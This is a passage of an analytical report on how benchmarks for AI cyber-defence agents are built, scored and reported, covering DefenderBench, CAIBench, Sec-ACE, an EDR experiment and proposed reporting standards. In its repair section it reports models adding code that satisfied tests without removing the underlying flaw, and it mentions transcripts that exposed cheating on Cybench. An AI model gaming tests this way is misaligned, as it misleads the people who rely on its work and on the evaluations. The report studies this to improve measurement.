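Scores also depend on the logs an agent is given, and companies differ in what they record. Wang, Li and colleagues removed the network records, kept those from individual machines, and looked only at actions that the remaining records could still prove. Across eleven models, coverage fell by 1.6 points, from 27.5% to 25.9%. But 35.5% of the actions that the agents had covered with full logs were missing from the new reports, while other actions appeared for the first time. GPT-5.6 Luna's coverage rose from 24.4% to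 43.9%. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs, but an agent may not find the same things in a company with different logs.

Written instructions can affect scores more than any of these factors. When Wang and colleagues added response-team guidance to SecRespond, Opus 4.7's score for detecting the mechanisms that let an attacker keep access rose from 68% to 88%, and its planning score for the same mechanisms rose from 49% to 75%.

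### When the security product acts by itself

A log search only returns records, but an EDR product may act without being asked, which makes it difficult to say what the agent achieved. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) studied this with Microsoft Defender XDR, a commercial product that can cut off a user account when it suspects an attack. The agent had to choose Defender's protection rules for a test network of eight machines. The attacks came from NodeZero, an automated attack-testing product from Horizon3.ai, where both authors work.

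Each experiment was a loop:

1. NodeZero attacks the network before the agent has changed anything, which gives a baseline.
2. The agent receives records of the attack and of Defender's reactions, and chooses which rules should block activity, only log it, or stay off.
3. The test software applies the choices, and NodeZero attacks again.
4. The agent receives the new records and can change the rules again, until it has no suitable rules left to add or reaches ten rounds.

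The agent had a budget here too, but for rule changes rather than money. Switching a rule from off to blocking counted as 0.33 against a limit of 0.66 per round. The limit stands for the time a company needs to check that a new rule won't interrupt ordinary work.

Prinos and Brush tested two agents, one using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the other Foundation-Sec-8B, a small security model from Cisco. They ran four pairs of experiments over nine days, with 20 attacks in all. They could separate the agents' effect from Defender's because Defender records a block by a chosen rule and an automatic containment as different types of event. Their counts add up to 4,758 blocks after the baselines. The agents' rules made 51 of these, or about 1%, and Defender made the rest by itself.

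The true share could be higher, because Defender reports a rule at most once an hour for each process but reports every automatic containment. However, some of the agents' blocks were useless. One of the two main rules is meant to stop the theft of login credentials, but it fired mostly on ordinary Windows activity rather than on NodeZero.

Defender's behaviour also changed during the test. In two baseline attacks two days apart, with the same settings and no rules from the agents, it recorded 111 containment events and then 991. New types of containment also appeared in its records over that period. The change was partly due to old alerts, which raised Defender's risk rating for the machines and made it intervene sooner. After the second pair of runs, Prinos and Brush cleared the alerts and risk ratings between runs, and the next two baselines had 2 and 71 events. NodeZero also added some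 variation because it doesn't always take the same path.

The last pair shows how a simple count of blocks can mislead, since it ranks an agent that changed nothing far above one that switched on three protections. Sonnet 4.6 switched on the three protections, and the main types of containment event fell from 71 to 34. Foundation-Sec-8B's only decision was to leave one protection off, which changed nothing, and the same types of event rose to 924.

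Turning off Defender's automatic response would isolate the agent's contribution, but Microsoft's default is full automation, so the result might not apply to companies that use the product. Prinos and Brush recommend leaving it on and reporting Defender's contribution and the agent's side by side. This approach still requires several baseline attacks spread over the test period, because a single baseline can be out of date two days later.

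### Comparing models and comparing systems

A test compares models fairly only if everything else stays the same. Apart from the refused host, SecRespond comes close because it gave all 23 models the same harness, tools, instructions and evidence. APTInvestBench also comes close in its comparison of eleven models, which it ran in Codex. Each ranking still applies to only one harness, and another might suit some of the models better.

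The BOTS and Cybench results in *Beyond Success Rate* reflect both the models and the services that run them. Kassianik and colleagues counted six failed connections and similar errors as Cybench failures for MiniMax M3, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure what a customer would get. The spending limit also makes the results depend on the models' prices, as it does in the software-repair benchmark CyberGym-E2E. A limit on steps would remove the effect of price but favour models that do more in each step.

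CyberGym-E2E also mostly tests each developer's model in that developer's own harness, so its scores compare whole systems, except where two models share a harness and a budget. The blocks counted in the EDR experiment came from an agent, a security product and alerts left by earlier attacks, so the experiment doesn't compare its two models alone.

A company buying a complete product should prefer a test of the whole system, provided the test uses the same version and settings. A company choosing a model for its own existing harness learns more from a test that changes only the model.

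## What have attempts to combine the benchmarks achieved?

Running several benchmarks in one framework can keep the harness and budget the same across different tasks. The main attempts are DefenderBench and CAIBench, both from 2025, and Sec-ACE, which Cisco released on December 2, 2026. They have made it easier to run many tests, but scores on different parts of the same framework still can't be compared.

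### Four levels of consolidation

Suppose two benchmarks both use the invented SSH intrusion. One asks ten questions about it, and the other asks the agent to flag every malicious log record. Designers could combine them at four levels:

- Shared packaging means that one installation can run both tests, each with its own agent and rules.
- A shared harness gives the model the same agent loop, tools and limits in both tests.
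- Shared scoring applies the same rule to both, such as the share of the attacker's actions that the agent supported with evidence.
- A shared scale makes a score of 60 stand for the same level of ability on either test, so that the scores can be compared or averaged.

Scoring two benchmarks the same way doesn't make their results comparable, because one test may be harder than the other. The same agent might find 80% of a careless attacker's actions and 20% of a patient one's. Xu and colleagues list the best published results on many security benchmarks in their survey, but they offer the figures as reference points within each benchmark, not for ranking across benchmarks.

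### DefenderBench: one average for eight tasks

*DefenderBench* (Zhang, Côté and colleagues, 2025) contains eight tasks built from public datasets and a public network simulator. Its authors are from Microsoft and the University of British Columbia, and Microsoft hosts the code. In two tasks, the agent attacks a simulated network. In the other six, it identifies malicious messages and phishing websites, answers multiple-choice questions from CTIBench, decides whether C code is vulnerable (two tasks), and rewrites vulnerable code to fix it.

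Despite the name, none of the tasks involves alerts or logs. Outside the network simulation, the prompt contains all the information the model needs. The model has up to five steps, but the extra ones only let it correct a badly formatted answer. So only the two attack tasks test agents in the sense used here.

Zhang and colleagues standardised the instructions, the step limits and a simple agent, and averaged five runs of each test. The choice of agent can still favour some models. When they changed the agent to reason step by step before each action, GPT-4o's average on the network tasks rose from 56.3% to 73.3%, while Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 61.1% to 44.5%. GPT-4o's lead in the overall score grew from 0.8 points to 7.9.

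The tasks use three kinds of score. The network tasks count the share of machines the agent controls at the end. Most of the others use macro-F1, which calculates F1 separately for each possible answer and averages the results. The repair task uses CodeBLEU, a measure of how closely the model's code resembles the human fix. The overall score is a plain average:

DefenderBench score = sum of the eight task scores ÷ 8

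Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first with 81.65. The models are now old, but the results still show the effect of taking a plain average. The last two columns below are calculated from the published task scores.

| Model | DefenderBench score | Two attack tasks | Other six tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 81.65 | 100.0 | 75.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning | 78.40 | 88.3 | 75.1 |
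| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.00 | 78.3 | 73.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 72.07 | 68.3 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.81 | 66.7 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 69.52 | 56.3 | 73.9 |

The overall scores of these six models span 12 points, but their averages on the other six tasks span only about 2. The attack tasks make up a quarter of the formula but largely determine the ranking, because scores on them vary much more. Choosing a model for defence by its DefenderBench score would therefore mostly mean choosing the one that is best at attacking two simulated networks.

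The repair score has a worse problem, which is that a program that returned the vulnerable code unchanged scored 83.24, more than any model. Fixing a vulnerability often takes only a small edit, so the unrepaired code closely resembles the repaired version. GPT-4.1 scored 54.80 on this task and would have gained 3.6 points overall by returning the code unchanged. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that CodeBLEU may not reflect the quality of small repairs, but they still include it in the average.

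The two tasks on detecting vulnerable code also seem to draw on the same data. One uses Devign, a dataset of 27,318 samples, and the other uses a dataset whose three parts add up to 27,318. If the datasets are the same, the average counts one skill twice. The results for o3 would also be very odd, because it scored 59.6 on one task, the best of any model, and 30.8 on the other, well below the 50 that random guessing earned. A fault in running the test or reading the answers seems more likely than a real difference in ability.

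Some of the printed averages don't match the task scores. The table lists o4-mini's average as 50.80, but the model's eight scores average 59.41. The printed averages for o1-mini and o1-preview are almost 5 points too high. Correcting all three moves o4-mini from last to third among the five reasoning models.

### CAIBench: one framework with several kinds of result

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, October 2025) comb​ines more than 10,000 test items, covering CTF challenges, security knowledge, exercises on simulated networks, protection of personal data, and matches in which agents attack and defend at the same time. Most of the researchers work at Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that also makes the CAI harness and two of the tested models, alias0 and alias1.

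The hands-on tests run in containers, which are isolated software environments that anyone can recreate. Standard scripts run the knowledge and privacy tests. Although the tests are packaged together, the agents differ between categories. A single agent with one tool solves the CTF challenges, an attacking agent works on the simulated networks, and each side in a match has one agent for attack and one for defence.

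The results also come in different forms. The limits in the table come from the paper's labels "pass100@1" and "pass200@1", which appear to mean one attempt of up to 100 or 200 steps.

| Category | Kind of result | Models with a result, out of 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General CTF challenges (two sets) | Share solved, limit of 100 | 6 |
| Robotics CTF challenges | Share solved, limit of 100 | 1 |
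| Security knowledge (four tests) | Share of questions answered correctly | 5 |
| Simulated networks | Share solved, limit of 200 | 4 |
| Personal data | Precision, recall, F1 and F2 | 2 |
| Matches between models, 10 machines | Wins, ties and losses | 3 |
| Matches between complete agents, 2 machines | Wins, ties and losses | 4 |

CAIBench's results table has room for 88 entries if each test is counted once, but only 46 are filled. Only one model, alias1, has a result for every test in the table. CAIBench also includes 29 challenges from AutoPenBench, a test of breaking into systems, but the table has no column for them. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues write that CAIBench's parts contribute to a "unified evaluation score", but they don't report one. Because of the gaps, averaging each model's results would mean comparing models on different tests.

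The privacy column has gaps because Sanz-Gómez and colleagues excluded models that don't guarantee privacy under European data-protection law. That left only their own two models, which they compared with one commercial product for removing personal data. On a dataset of just 78 entries, their better model had an F1 of 0.46, against 0.35 for the product.

A record of wins and losses is even harder to compare with other scores, because it depends on the opponent. GPT-5 won 40% of its machines and Claude Sonnet 4 won 20%, but each played only against alias1, so these results don't show how the two would do against each other.

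The matches also combine attack and defence points in one total. A side earns 100 points for capturing a user's secret string, 200 for capturing the administrator's, and 13 each time its own service passes a check. Checks run every minute for 20 minutes, so a side can earn about 260 points for keeping its service running. It can earn these points even if its defending agent does nothing, as long as the attackers fail to disrupt the service.

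CAIBench has little defensive work outside these matches. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues describe its simulated networks as practice in incident response and threat hunting, but nearly all of the ten exercises involve breaking into a system. One does include forensic analysis and investigating a crontab.

### Knowledge against execution

CAIBench mainly concludes that models do much better on tests of security knowledge than on tasks that require applying it. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues report knowledge scores of 70–89% and execution scores of 20–50%. For example, the model alias1 correctly answered 89% of the questions in CyberMetric, a multiple-choice test, but solved only 50% of the simulated networks and 31% of the challenges in Cybench.

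Those percentages alone don't prove a gap between knowledge and execution, because the tests differ in difficulty. A model can guess some multiple-choice answers but can rarely guess the string that solves a CTF challenge. On the easier CTF set, alias1 solved 67%, not far below its 72% on the knowledge test SecEval. Enough easy challenges could make execution look as strong as knowledge.

Comparing the models with one another gives better evidence. The company's two models scored 88% and 89% on CyberMetric, but alias1 solved 31% of Cybench challenges and alias0 solved 14%. Of the four models tested on both benchmarks, GPT-5 scored lowest on CyberMetric and second-highest on Cybench. A high knowledge score was therefore a poor guide to which model could carry out an attack. Four models are a small sample, but the same problem applies to *CyberSOCEval* and other question-answering tests of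 defence.

These scores are now out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led on Cybench with 46% in CAIBench. Nine months later, GPT-5.5 reached 94% in *Beyond Success Rate*, although with a different harness and budget.

### The figure of 2.6

Sanz-Gómez and colleagues also report that matching a model with the right harness improved results by up to 2.6 times. They compared alias1 in CAI with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, GPT-5-Codex in Codex, and two other pairs. Both the model and the harness changed in each comparison, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the harness.

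The figure also compares unequal numbers of attempts. Alias1's total of 751 points combines its best scores from matches against four opponents, while each opponent's total comes from its one match against alias1. Alias1 averaged 69.6% of the points across its matches, 1.6 times the 42.6% that Claude Code and Codex each took in theirs. These results all come from 20-minute matches on two machines that Sanz-Gómez and colleagues rate as very easy.

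Alias Robotics chose the tests, built the harness and trained two of the models, so someone else needs to repeat its favourable results. This doesn't make the results false, and alias1 didn't win everywhere. It lost to GPT-5 on four machines and won on two, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat it on both general CTF sets.

### Sec-ACE: four families in one framework

Cisco's benchmark is the largest of these attempts to cover practical work. *Sec-ACE* (Yang and Karbasi, 2026) describes its 1,294 tasks in 18 categories, on which Cisco's AI research group tested 28 models. *GPT-6 пошла в атаку, Claude заняла оборону* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, lists the size of each task family and its leading model.

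| Family | Tasks | What decides the score | Best model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CTF challenges | 850 | Exact secret string or completed objective | GPT-6 Cyber, 78.9% |
| Attacks on live vulnerable systems | 229 | Exact secret string or completed objective | GPT-6 Cyber, 86.9% |
| Defensive investigations | 37 scenarios with 325 questions | Answer key | Claude Opus 5.5, 76.6% |
| Repair of known vulnerabilities | 178 | LLM judge | Claude Fable 5.1, 74.7% |

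The CTF challenges come from competitions held between 2023 and 2026. The live systems reproduce 97 real vulnerabilities, including the flaw behind the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax. In the defensive scenarios, agents examine Windows telemetry, reconstruct what attackers did and analyse phishing campaigns. About 40 of the repair tasks concern software used to build AI systems.

The 37 defensive scenarios make up 2.9% of the tasks, so an average over all 1,294 would mostly measure skill at CTF challenges. Separate scores for each task family avoid this problem. The defensive part is still larger than the checkpoint benchmarks described earlier, which cover eight to twelve attacks or machines. Assuming the same correlation of 0.2, its 325 questions in 37 scenarios would contain about as much information as 127 independent questions, compared with 44 for SecRespond.

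One agent with a command line and file tools works on the CTF, attack and defence tasks, and another, mini-SWE-agent, works on the repairs. The framework limits resources and records each agent's steps, time and cost. According to Antipov, the average cost of a CTF task ranged from $0.06 to $3.84 across models. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model, solved 63.4%, more than any of the three most expensive.

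### The missing attack scores

No model led in every family, but ten of the 28 couldn't have, because they have no offensive results. The lack of an overall leader is therefore weak evidence that attack and defence are separate skills. Yang and Karbasi explain that for eight of the ten, the provider either refused offensive tasks or doesn't serve the model.

Those ten models hold seven of the eight best defence scores. If defence scores were unrelated to the missing results, the ten would hold about three of those places on average, and seven or more only about one time in 1,400. The most likely explanation is that AI companies put the tightest restrictions on their most capable models, and refusing to attack probably doesn't make a model better at defence.

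The gaps make it harder to compare the same model across different kinds of work, which is the main promise of a combined benchmark. In attack, GPT-6 Cyber leads at most 17 other models, only one of which is among the eight best defenders. The missing models might have beaten it.

Refusals may also affect the remaining scores. 商傳媒's *資安代理人防禦成效難量化 開源基準Sec-ACE測評出爐* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on results up to November 10, notes that models capable of attacks refused to varying degrees when they faced real vulnerabilities. A model that refuses offensive tasks would score near zero in *Beyond Success Rate* but might have no attack score in Sec-ACE.

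### Three checks on a repair

Sec-ACE grades repairs much better than DefenderBench because it tests more than how closely a patch resembles a human fix. An LLM judge reads the agent's patch alongside the published description of the vulnerability and decides whether the patch fixes it. Sec-ACE also reports whether a known exploit still works against the patched program, and whether the program passes the project's own tests, which the agent can't see. According to Antipov, these two checks cover only the tasks for which they are available.

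Each check can miss a faulty patch. Suppose a web application lets an attacker read private files by putting "../" in a file name. A patch that blocks that exact text would stop the known exploit but might let through another spelling of the same path, which a judge could notice. A patch that switched off file downloads would stop every exploit, but the project's tests would probably fail. A judge could approve code that looks right but breaks when it runs.

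The rate at which Sec-ACE's checks disagree would show how much to trust the headline score of 74.7%, which rests on the judge alone. Neither Antipov nor 商傳媒 reports this rate. Results from elsewhere suggest it could be substantial. On *PatchBench*, many patches stopped the original crash but failed other checks. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet's *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* tested two models from 2026 on six complex vulnerabilities. The models often added code that satisfied the tests without removing the underlying flaw, and sometimes changed how the program behaved. These vulnerabilities were unusually difficult, so the results don't predict how often Sec-ACE's checks disagree.

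### Windows hunting and possible reuse

The best score on Sec-ACE's questions about hunting for threats in Windows telemetry was 64.3%, far above the best recall of 3.8% on the Cyber Defense Benchmark, which also uses Windows logs. Sec-ACE tested later models, which may be better, but its agents also have questions to guide them.

It isn't clear whether Sec-ACE and the Cyber Defense Benchmark use the same recordings. The Cyber Defense Benchmark draws on a public collection that anyone may reuse, and Antipov describes Sec-ACE's Windows logs without naming their source. Cisco has published the test data and code, so comparing the records could settle the question. If they match, the two benchmarks would provide less independent evidence than they appear to. A model that had seen the original recordings in training might also do better on Sec-ACE, unless Cisco disguised the names and times as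 Chona and colleagues did.

Cisco isn't a neutral party either, because it develops its own security models, including Foundation-Sec-8B, the small model in the earlier experiment with Microsoft Defender. Ashish Goel, a Stanford professor whom Yang and Karbasi quote, still praises the company as well placed to maintain a benchmark independently of model developers. Publishing the tasks and code reduces the concern about neutrality, because others can rerun the tests.

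### Where each attempt stands

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for evaluating language models, provides common parts for building benchmarks. An Inspect task combines a dataset, a solver (the procedure or agent that produces answers) and a scorer, so a team can replace the agent while keeping the data and scorer. Benchmarks developed elsewhere can also run in Inspect, and *Beyond Success Rate* cites a version of Cybench made for it.

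| Attempt | Shared packaging | Shared harness | Shared scoring | Shared scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DefenderBench | Yes | Yes, one simple agent | No, three kinds of score | No, although it publishes an average |
| CAIBench | Yes | In part, with different agents for different categories | No | No |
| Sec-ACE | Yes | Mostly, with a separate agent for repairs | In part: percentages throughout, but from different kinds of grading | No |
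| Inspect | Yes | Only if users choose the same agent and limits | Only if the benchmarks' designers choose the same scorer | No |

Packaging is easiest because it leaves the original tests largely unchanged. A shared harness takes more work and suits some tasks better than others, which may be why Cisco uses a separate agent for repairs. Berriche and colleagues' harness goes further towards shared scoring, but only for question answering.

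DefenderBench is the only one of the four to publish a single overall score, and it shows why averaging isn't enough to create a shared scale. Sec-ACE's percentages could easily be misread in the same way. GPT-6 Cyber's 78.9% on CTF challenges and Claude Opus 5.5's 76.6% on investigations don't show that one model attacks about as well as the other defends, even though the scores are close.

Combining benchmarks has also created new versions of old ones. DefenderBench uses a sample of 500 multiple-choice questions from CTIBench and scores them by macro-F1, while CAIBench draws on the same question set and reports the percentage correct. The number of Cybench challenges also varies. Zhang and colleagues give 40, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues list 38 in their description of CAIBench and 35 in their results, and the 117 attempts per model in *Beyond Success Rate* imply 39. Cybench scores from different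 papers may therefore cover different sets of challenges.

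## What would a common standard need?

The combined benchmarks put many tests in one place, but a score of 60 on one part may still represent less ability than a score of 50 on another. Readers need more information about the scores they already have. A common standard would therefore address how designers describe their tasks and how testers report their results before it addressed comparing scores across tests.

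### Describing the task

Broad labels hide large differences. SIABench and ALERT-BENCH both test alert triage, but only ALERT-BENCH makes the agent search for its evidence. A shared task description would cover four points:

- The response stage: where the work begins and ends, for example from the first alert to containment.
- The evidence: what the agent receives at the start, what it can search, and which records are missing.
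- The permitted actions: whether the agent can only read, or can also change settings, disable accounts and disconnect machines.
- The form of the answer: a choice from a list, a set of log records, a written report or a repaired system.

Each task also needs a stable identifier and a version number, because names are easy to confuse. GreyNoise publishes an AI Cyber Index, and *Artificial Analysis Cyber Index tests defensive AI security models* (Daws, 2026) covers a different index with almost the same name.

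### What a result should report

Berriche and colleagues recommend in their audit that every benchmark publish an "evaluation pipeline card" for each scored task, because tasks within a benchmark may use different prompts, limits and scoring rules. The card lists the questions and where their answers came from, the exact prompt, the model settings, how the model's answers are read and marked, and the known weak points. It should exist both as a readable document and as a file that software can compare with other cards.

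Their sample card, for CTIBench's severity task, shows why the weak points belong there. The prompt requires the severity rating on the last line, but the released code accepts the last rating anywhere in the response. The two rules give different results for 30.4% of the responses in which at least one finds a rating.

The model's name, the date and the results go in a separate record for each run, so many runs can refer to one card. For a commercial model, Berriche and colleagues ask for the exact model identifier and the time of the run. If an LLM judge marks the answers, testers should keep its version, prompt and settings fixed.

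The audit covered question answering, so the run record for an agent needs more detail. It should identify the harness and its version, the tools, and the limits on money, time and steps. It should give the number of attempts and how the tester combined their results, and count refusals, crashes and invalid answers separately. It should also state the number of attempts or questions used as the denominator of the success rate.

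None of this requires every tester to use the same harness. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), separates marking outputs from producing them. Marking should be the same for every model. Prompts and settings should also be the same if the tester wants to compare models under identical conditions, but may differ if the aim is to find the best each model can do. Both aims are reasonable, and the record should state which one the tester had.

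### A sample record

The following record is for an invented benchmark of 20 intrusions similar to the SSH case. An agent tried each one three times.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Task | Server intrusions, version 1.2: investigate, contain and remove |
| Evidence at the start | Two alerts, searchable logs and a command line on every machine |
| Permitted actions | Disconnect machines, disable accounts, delete files; no web access |
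| Form of answer | The state of the network afterwards, and a written report |
| Model and harness | Model M, version of November 3, 2026; harness H, version 4.1 |
| Limit per attempt | $5 and 60 minutes |
| Attempts | 60 |
| Refusals | 3 |
| Crashes and attempts that ran out of budget | 4 |
| Unreadable reports | 2 |
| Attempts graded | 51 |
| Successes | 27 |
| Denominator | All 60 attempts |
| Score | 45%, with a standard error of 9.1 points |
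| Score with correct findings supplied | 44 of 60, or 73.3% |
| Tester | University laboratory with no stake in the model or harness |
| Stored files | Commands, tool outputs, reports, grades and final disk images |

A reader who disagrees with the denominator can change it. Excluding the three refusals gives 27 ÷ 57 = 47.4%, and excluding every ungraded attempt gives 27 ÷ 51 = 52.9%.

With results for individual incidents, readers can recalculate a score under different rules and check its standard error. Suppose the agent solved five incidents in all three attempts, four in two attempts, four in one, and seven in none. A benchmark that keeps the best of three attempts would report 65% (13 of 20), while one that requires success every time would report 25% (5 of 20). The standard error of 9.1 points comes from the variation between the 20 incidents. Treating the 60 attempts as independent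 would give 6.4 points, which is too low.

Repeated attempts also show whether an agent fails consistently or unpredictably. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), based on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, recommends running every task several times, and the Princeton researchers used five runs. They point out that of two agents with the same accuracy, one may always fail on the same tasks, which a company can keep away from it, while the other may fail unpredictably. In the sample record, the seven incidents that the agent never solved may share a feature that it can't handle. The eight that it solved only sometimes are a reason not to let it work alone.

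### Outputs that others can re-score

As Berriche and colleagues recommend, testers should also keep the raw outputs, so that others can re-score them without paying to run the model again.

An agent's raw output includes its transcript, which is the full record of its messages, commands and results. If the agent changes a system, testers also need a copy of the system's final state. With both, a researcher could later check whether the agent copied the crontab line before deleting it, even if the original benchmark gave no credit for preserving evidence.

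The Princeton researchers did something similar with a customer-service test. They had a language model check transcripts against rules such as charging the correct amount. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which the final scores would not have revealed. NIST's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* also describes using transcripts to find cheating of the kind CAISI discovered on Cybench.

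Publishing transcripts can reveal the incident and its answers. Berriche and colleagues withhold the content of individual questions when they export their results. A benchmark's operator could let approved outsiders re-score the transcripts privately, then publish them once the benchmark no longer uses the incident.

### Both kinds of grading on the same incidents

The sample record includes both a component-level score and an end-to-end score. The agent removed the attacker in 73.3% of attempts when the testers supplied correct findings, and in 45% when it had to investigate first. Both tests used the same 20 incidents, so differences between incidents can't explain the 28.3-point gap.

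The pairing works only if the two tests are otherwise alike. An agent that is given the findings saves much of its budget, so part of the gap could come from having more money left for repairs. Testers could reduce this effect by setting aside the same amount for the response in both tests. They must also reset the agent between tests so that it can't carry the correct findings from one to the other. CyberGym-E2E already pairs results this way for software repair, and an incident-response benchmark could copy the design.

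### Choices that need human judgement

Software can log settings, count unreadable answers and recalculate scores, but according to Berriche and colleagues, it can't settle what a benchmark is meant to measure. People have to decide which abilities a test should cover, whether naming a related attacker group deserves partial credit, and which names count as the same group.

People also have to check the answer key. In the audit, most models disagreed with the key on 1,140 questions. An automated checker with web search examined 998 of these and judged the key wrong on 238 and right on 653. People then validated the checker's work. Looking for questions where most models disagree with the key is therefore an easy way to find suspicious answers, but changing the key in every such case would introduce more errors than it removed. Berriche and colleagues recommend regular audits because security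 facts change.

Incident response adds harder choices. Designers must decide how much lost service is acceptable and whether rebuilding a server earns the same credit as cleaning it. As with checkpoint weights, a standard can require them to publish these choices and test reasonable alternatives. If the scoring rules of similar tests can't be reconciled, Berriche and colleagues advise reporting the results as separate measurements.

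### Linking scores from two tests

Common records don't put scores on a common scale. One way to do that is to use agents that took both tests. Suppose three agents scored 60, 70 and 80 on test A, and 10, 15 and 20 on test B. A fourth took only test A and scored 76. Linear linking finds the score on B that is equally far from the average, measured in standard deviations (SD), which describe how widely scores spread:

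score on B = mean of B + (SD of B ÷ SD of A) × (score on A − mean of A) = 15 + (5 ÷ 10) × (76 − 70) = 18

This assumes both tests measure the same ability. Suppose the same three agents scored 15, 20 and 10 on test B, in that order. The mean and standard deviation would be the same, so the formula would still turn 76 into 18. But the best agent on A would be the worst on B, so the 18 would be meaningless.

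Weak rank agreement is therefore a reason not to link two tests. The agreement the audit found between CTIBench and AthenaBench is too weak to support a link, even on similar tasks. Researchers should align the scoring, then check the rankings again.

Three agents are also far too few in practice. If the third had scored 26 on test B instead of 20, a score of 76 on A would correspond to about 22 instead of 18. A straight line can also give impossible scores, such as −2.5 on B for a score of 35 on A.

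Each shared agent must also be identical in both tests, including its harness and budget. SecRespond and the Cyber Defense Benchmark, for example, have four models in common but use different harnesses, so linking the two tests through those models would mix differences between the tests with differences between the harnesses.

### One scale from many tests

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, replaces the straight line with a curve that stays between 0 and 100%. It places agents and test items on one scale. An item could be a question or a whole incident, and its difficulty is the ability at which an agent has a 50% chance of success:

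chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Discrimination, a, is how sharply an item separates stronger agents from weaker ones. For example, if a is 1 for every item, an agent with an ability of 1 would find the crontab line 88% of the time if that item had a difficulty of −1, and would discover the stolen key 27% of the time if that item had a difficulty of 2. Researchers estimate all the abilities and difficulties together from the results. Two agents can then receive comparable scores without taking the same items, as long as other agents or shared items connect the two sets.

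The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, applies this idea to many benchmarks of general ability. It assigns each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, as if it were an exam question, and gives each model one overall score. A high score on such an index is a poor guide to whether a model can find a stolen key, because the index measures what its benchmarks have in common.

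In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model with a single ability to three unrelated datasets. Items from a word-puzzle test were generally harder than those from a science test, and varied more in difficulty. They expect the science test to go quickly from hard to too easy, while the puzzles should keep distinguishing stronger AI models from weaker ones for longer. Designers of defensive benchmarks could use the same analysis to decide which incidents to replace.

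NIST demonstrates a related method in its report AI 800-3, using 22 language models and three general benchmarks. The method estimates the difficulty of each question and how a model would do on a wider range of similar questions. A security team would want a similar estimate of performance beyond the benchmark, because its next incident won't be one of the benchmark's tasks.

Checkpoints don't fit the basic theory well. It assumes that, once ability is taken into account, success on one item doesn't help predict success on another, but agents tend to pass or fail checkpoints on the same host together. Researchers could treat each incident as one item or add an effect for each incident to the statistical model, but existing benchmarks have too few incidents to estimate difficulty precisely. Investigation and repair may also need separate scales, since an AI model can rank very differently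 on each.

### Existing formats and guidance

*Every Eval Ever* is mainly a file format and public collection for test results, and it already covers much of the minimum report. Each record identifies who ran the test, their relationship to the model's developer, how they accessed the model, and which settings they used. It also gives each score's range and whether higher or lower is better, so software doesn't treat a low severity error as a bad result. An optional second file holds the individual answers or, for agents, the messages and tool calls.

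By May 2026 the collection covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Batzner and colleagues supply converters for three common testing frameworks, including Inspect. They keep conflicting results side by side, such as the scores of 63.7 and 48.8 that one model got on the general knowledge test MMLU under two different harnesses. Corrections and retractions follow a separate procedure, so nobody can quietly overwrite a record.

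A format can't supply information that testers never recorded. Averaged across the 31 reporting formats in the collection, only 27% of records name the service or software that ran the model, and 23% give the limit on answer length. Batzner and colleagues accept incomplete records because strict rules would exclude most existing results. That reason applies less to new defensive benchmarks, so a standard could make more of the fields compulsory for them.

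Berriche and colleagues have published their audit results in this format, which is a start for cybersecurity, but those results cover only question answering. The agent benchmarks that Batzner and colleagues name, such as SWE-bench, test work other than cyber defence, and no defensive agent benchmark appears to have adopted the format. The format also only partly supports systems with several agents, which could be a problem for designs such as AIDA, where one agent challenges another.

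Official guidance is broader and less detailed. NIST's draft AI 800-2, from January 2026, contains voluntary practices for choosing and running automated benchmarks of language models and agents, and for analysing and reporting the results. According to the Princeton comment, the draft recommends that evaluators release transcripts, qualify their claims and consider publishing results for individual items. The NAAIMES document builds on the draft but excludes agent tests. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, sets out reporting principles for a wider range of tests.

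NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026 draft) instead gives organisations a four-stage method for building an assessment around their own goals, and it covers agents. A hospital and a bank could each use it to design a suitable test, but their scores would not be comparable. None of this guidance is specific to cyber defence, and no defensive agent benchmark appears to have adopted it as a reporting standard.

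### The precedent of MITRE's product tests

The security industry has tried to standardise testing before. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test*, MITRE's Charles Clancy recalls that earlier tests of security products each had their own process and scoring, which made results inconsistent. MITRE launched its ATT&CK Evaluations in 2019 to address this. Its staff imitate the methods of known attackers and publish how each product responded.

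MITRE Engenuity's *ATT&CK Evaluations* promised "no scores, rankings, or ratings", and MITRE again declined to rank vendors in its 2025 round. This lets buyers apply their own priorities, but Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that many practitioners struggle to interpret the results, because there is so much data and MITRE hasn't judged which outcomes are better. Detailed records for defensive agents would also need a short summary, such as the share of incidents resolved and the amount of service lost.

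Answer keys can also be hard to write when an attack resembles normal activity. Forrester reports that MITRE dropped one test from the 2025 round because the attack, a change to a login system's trust settings, was too difficult to distinguish from legitimate administration.

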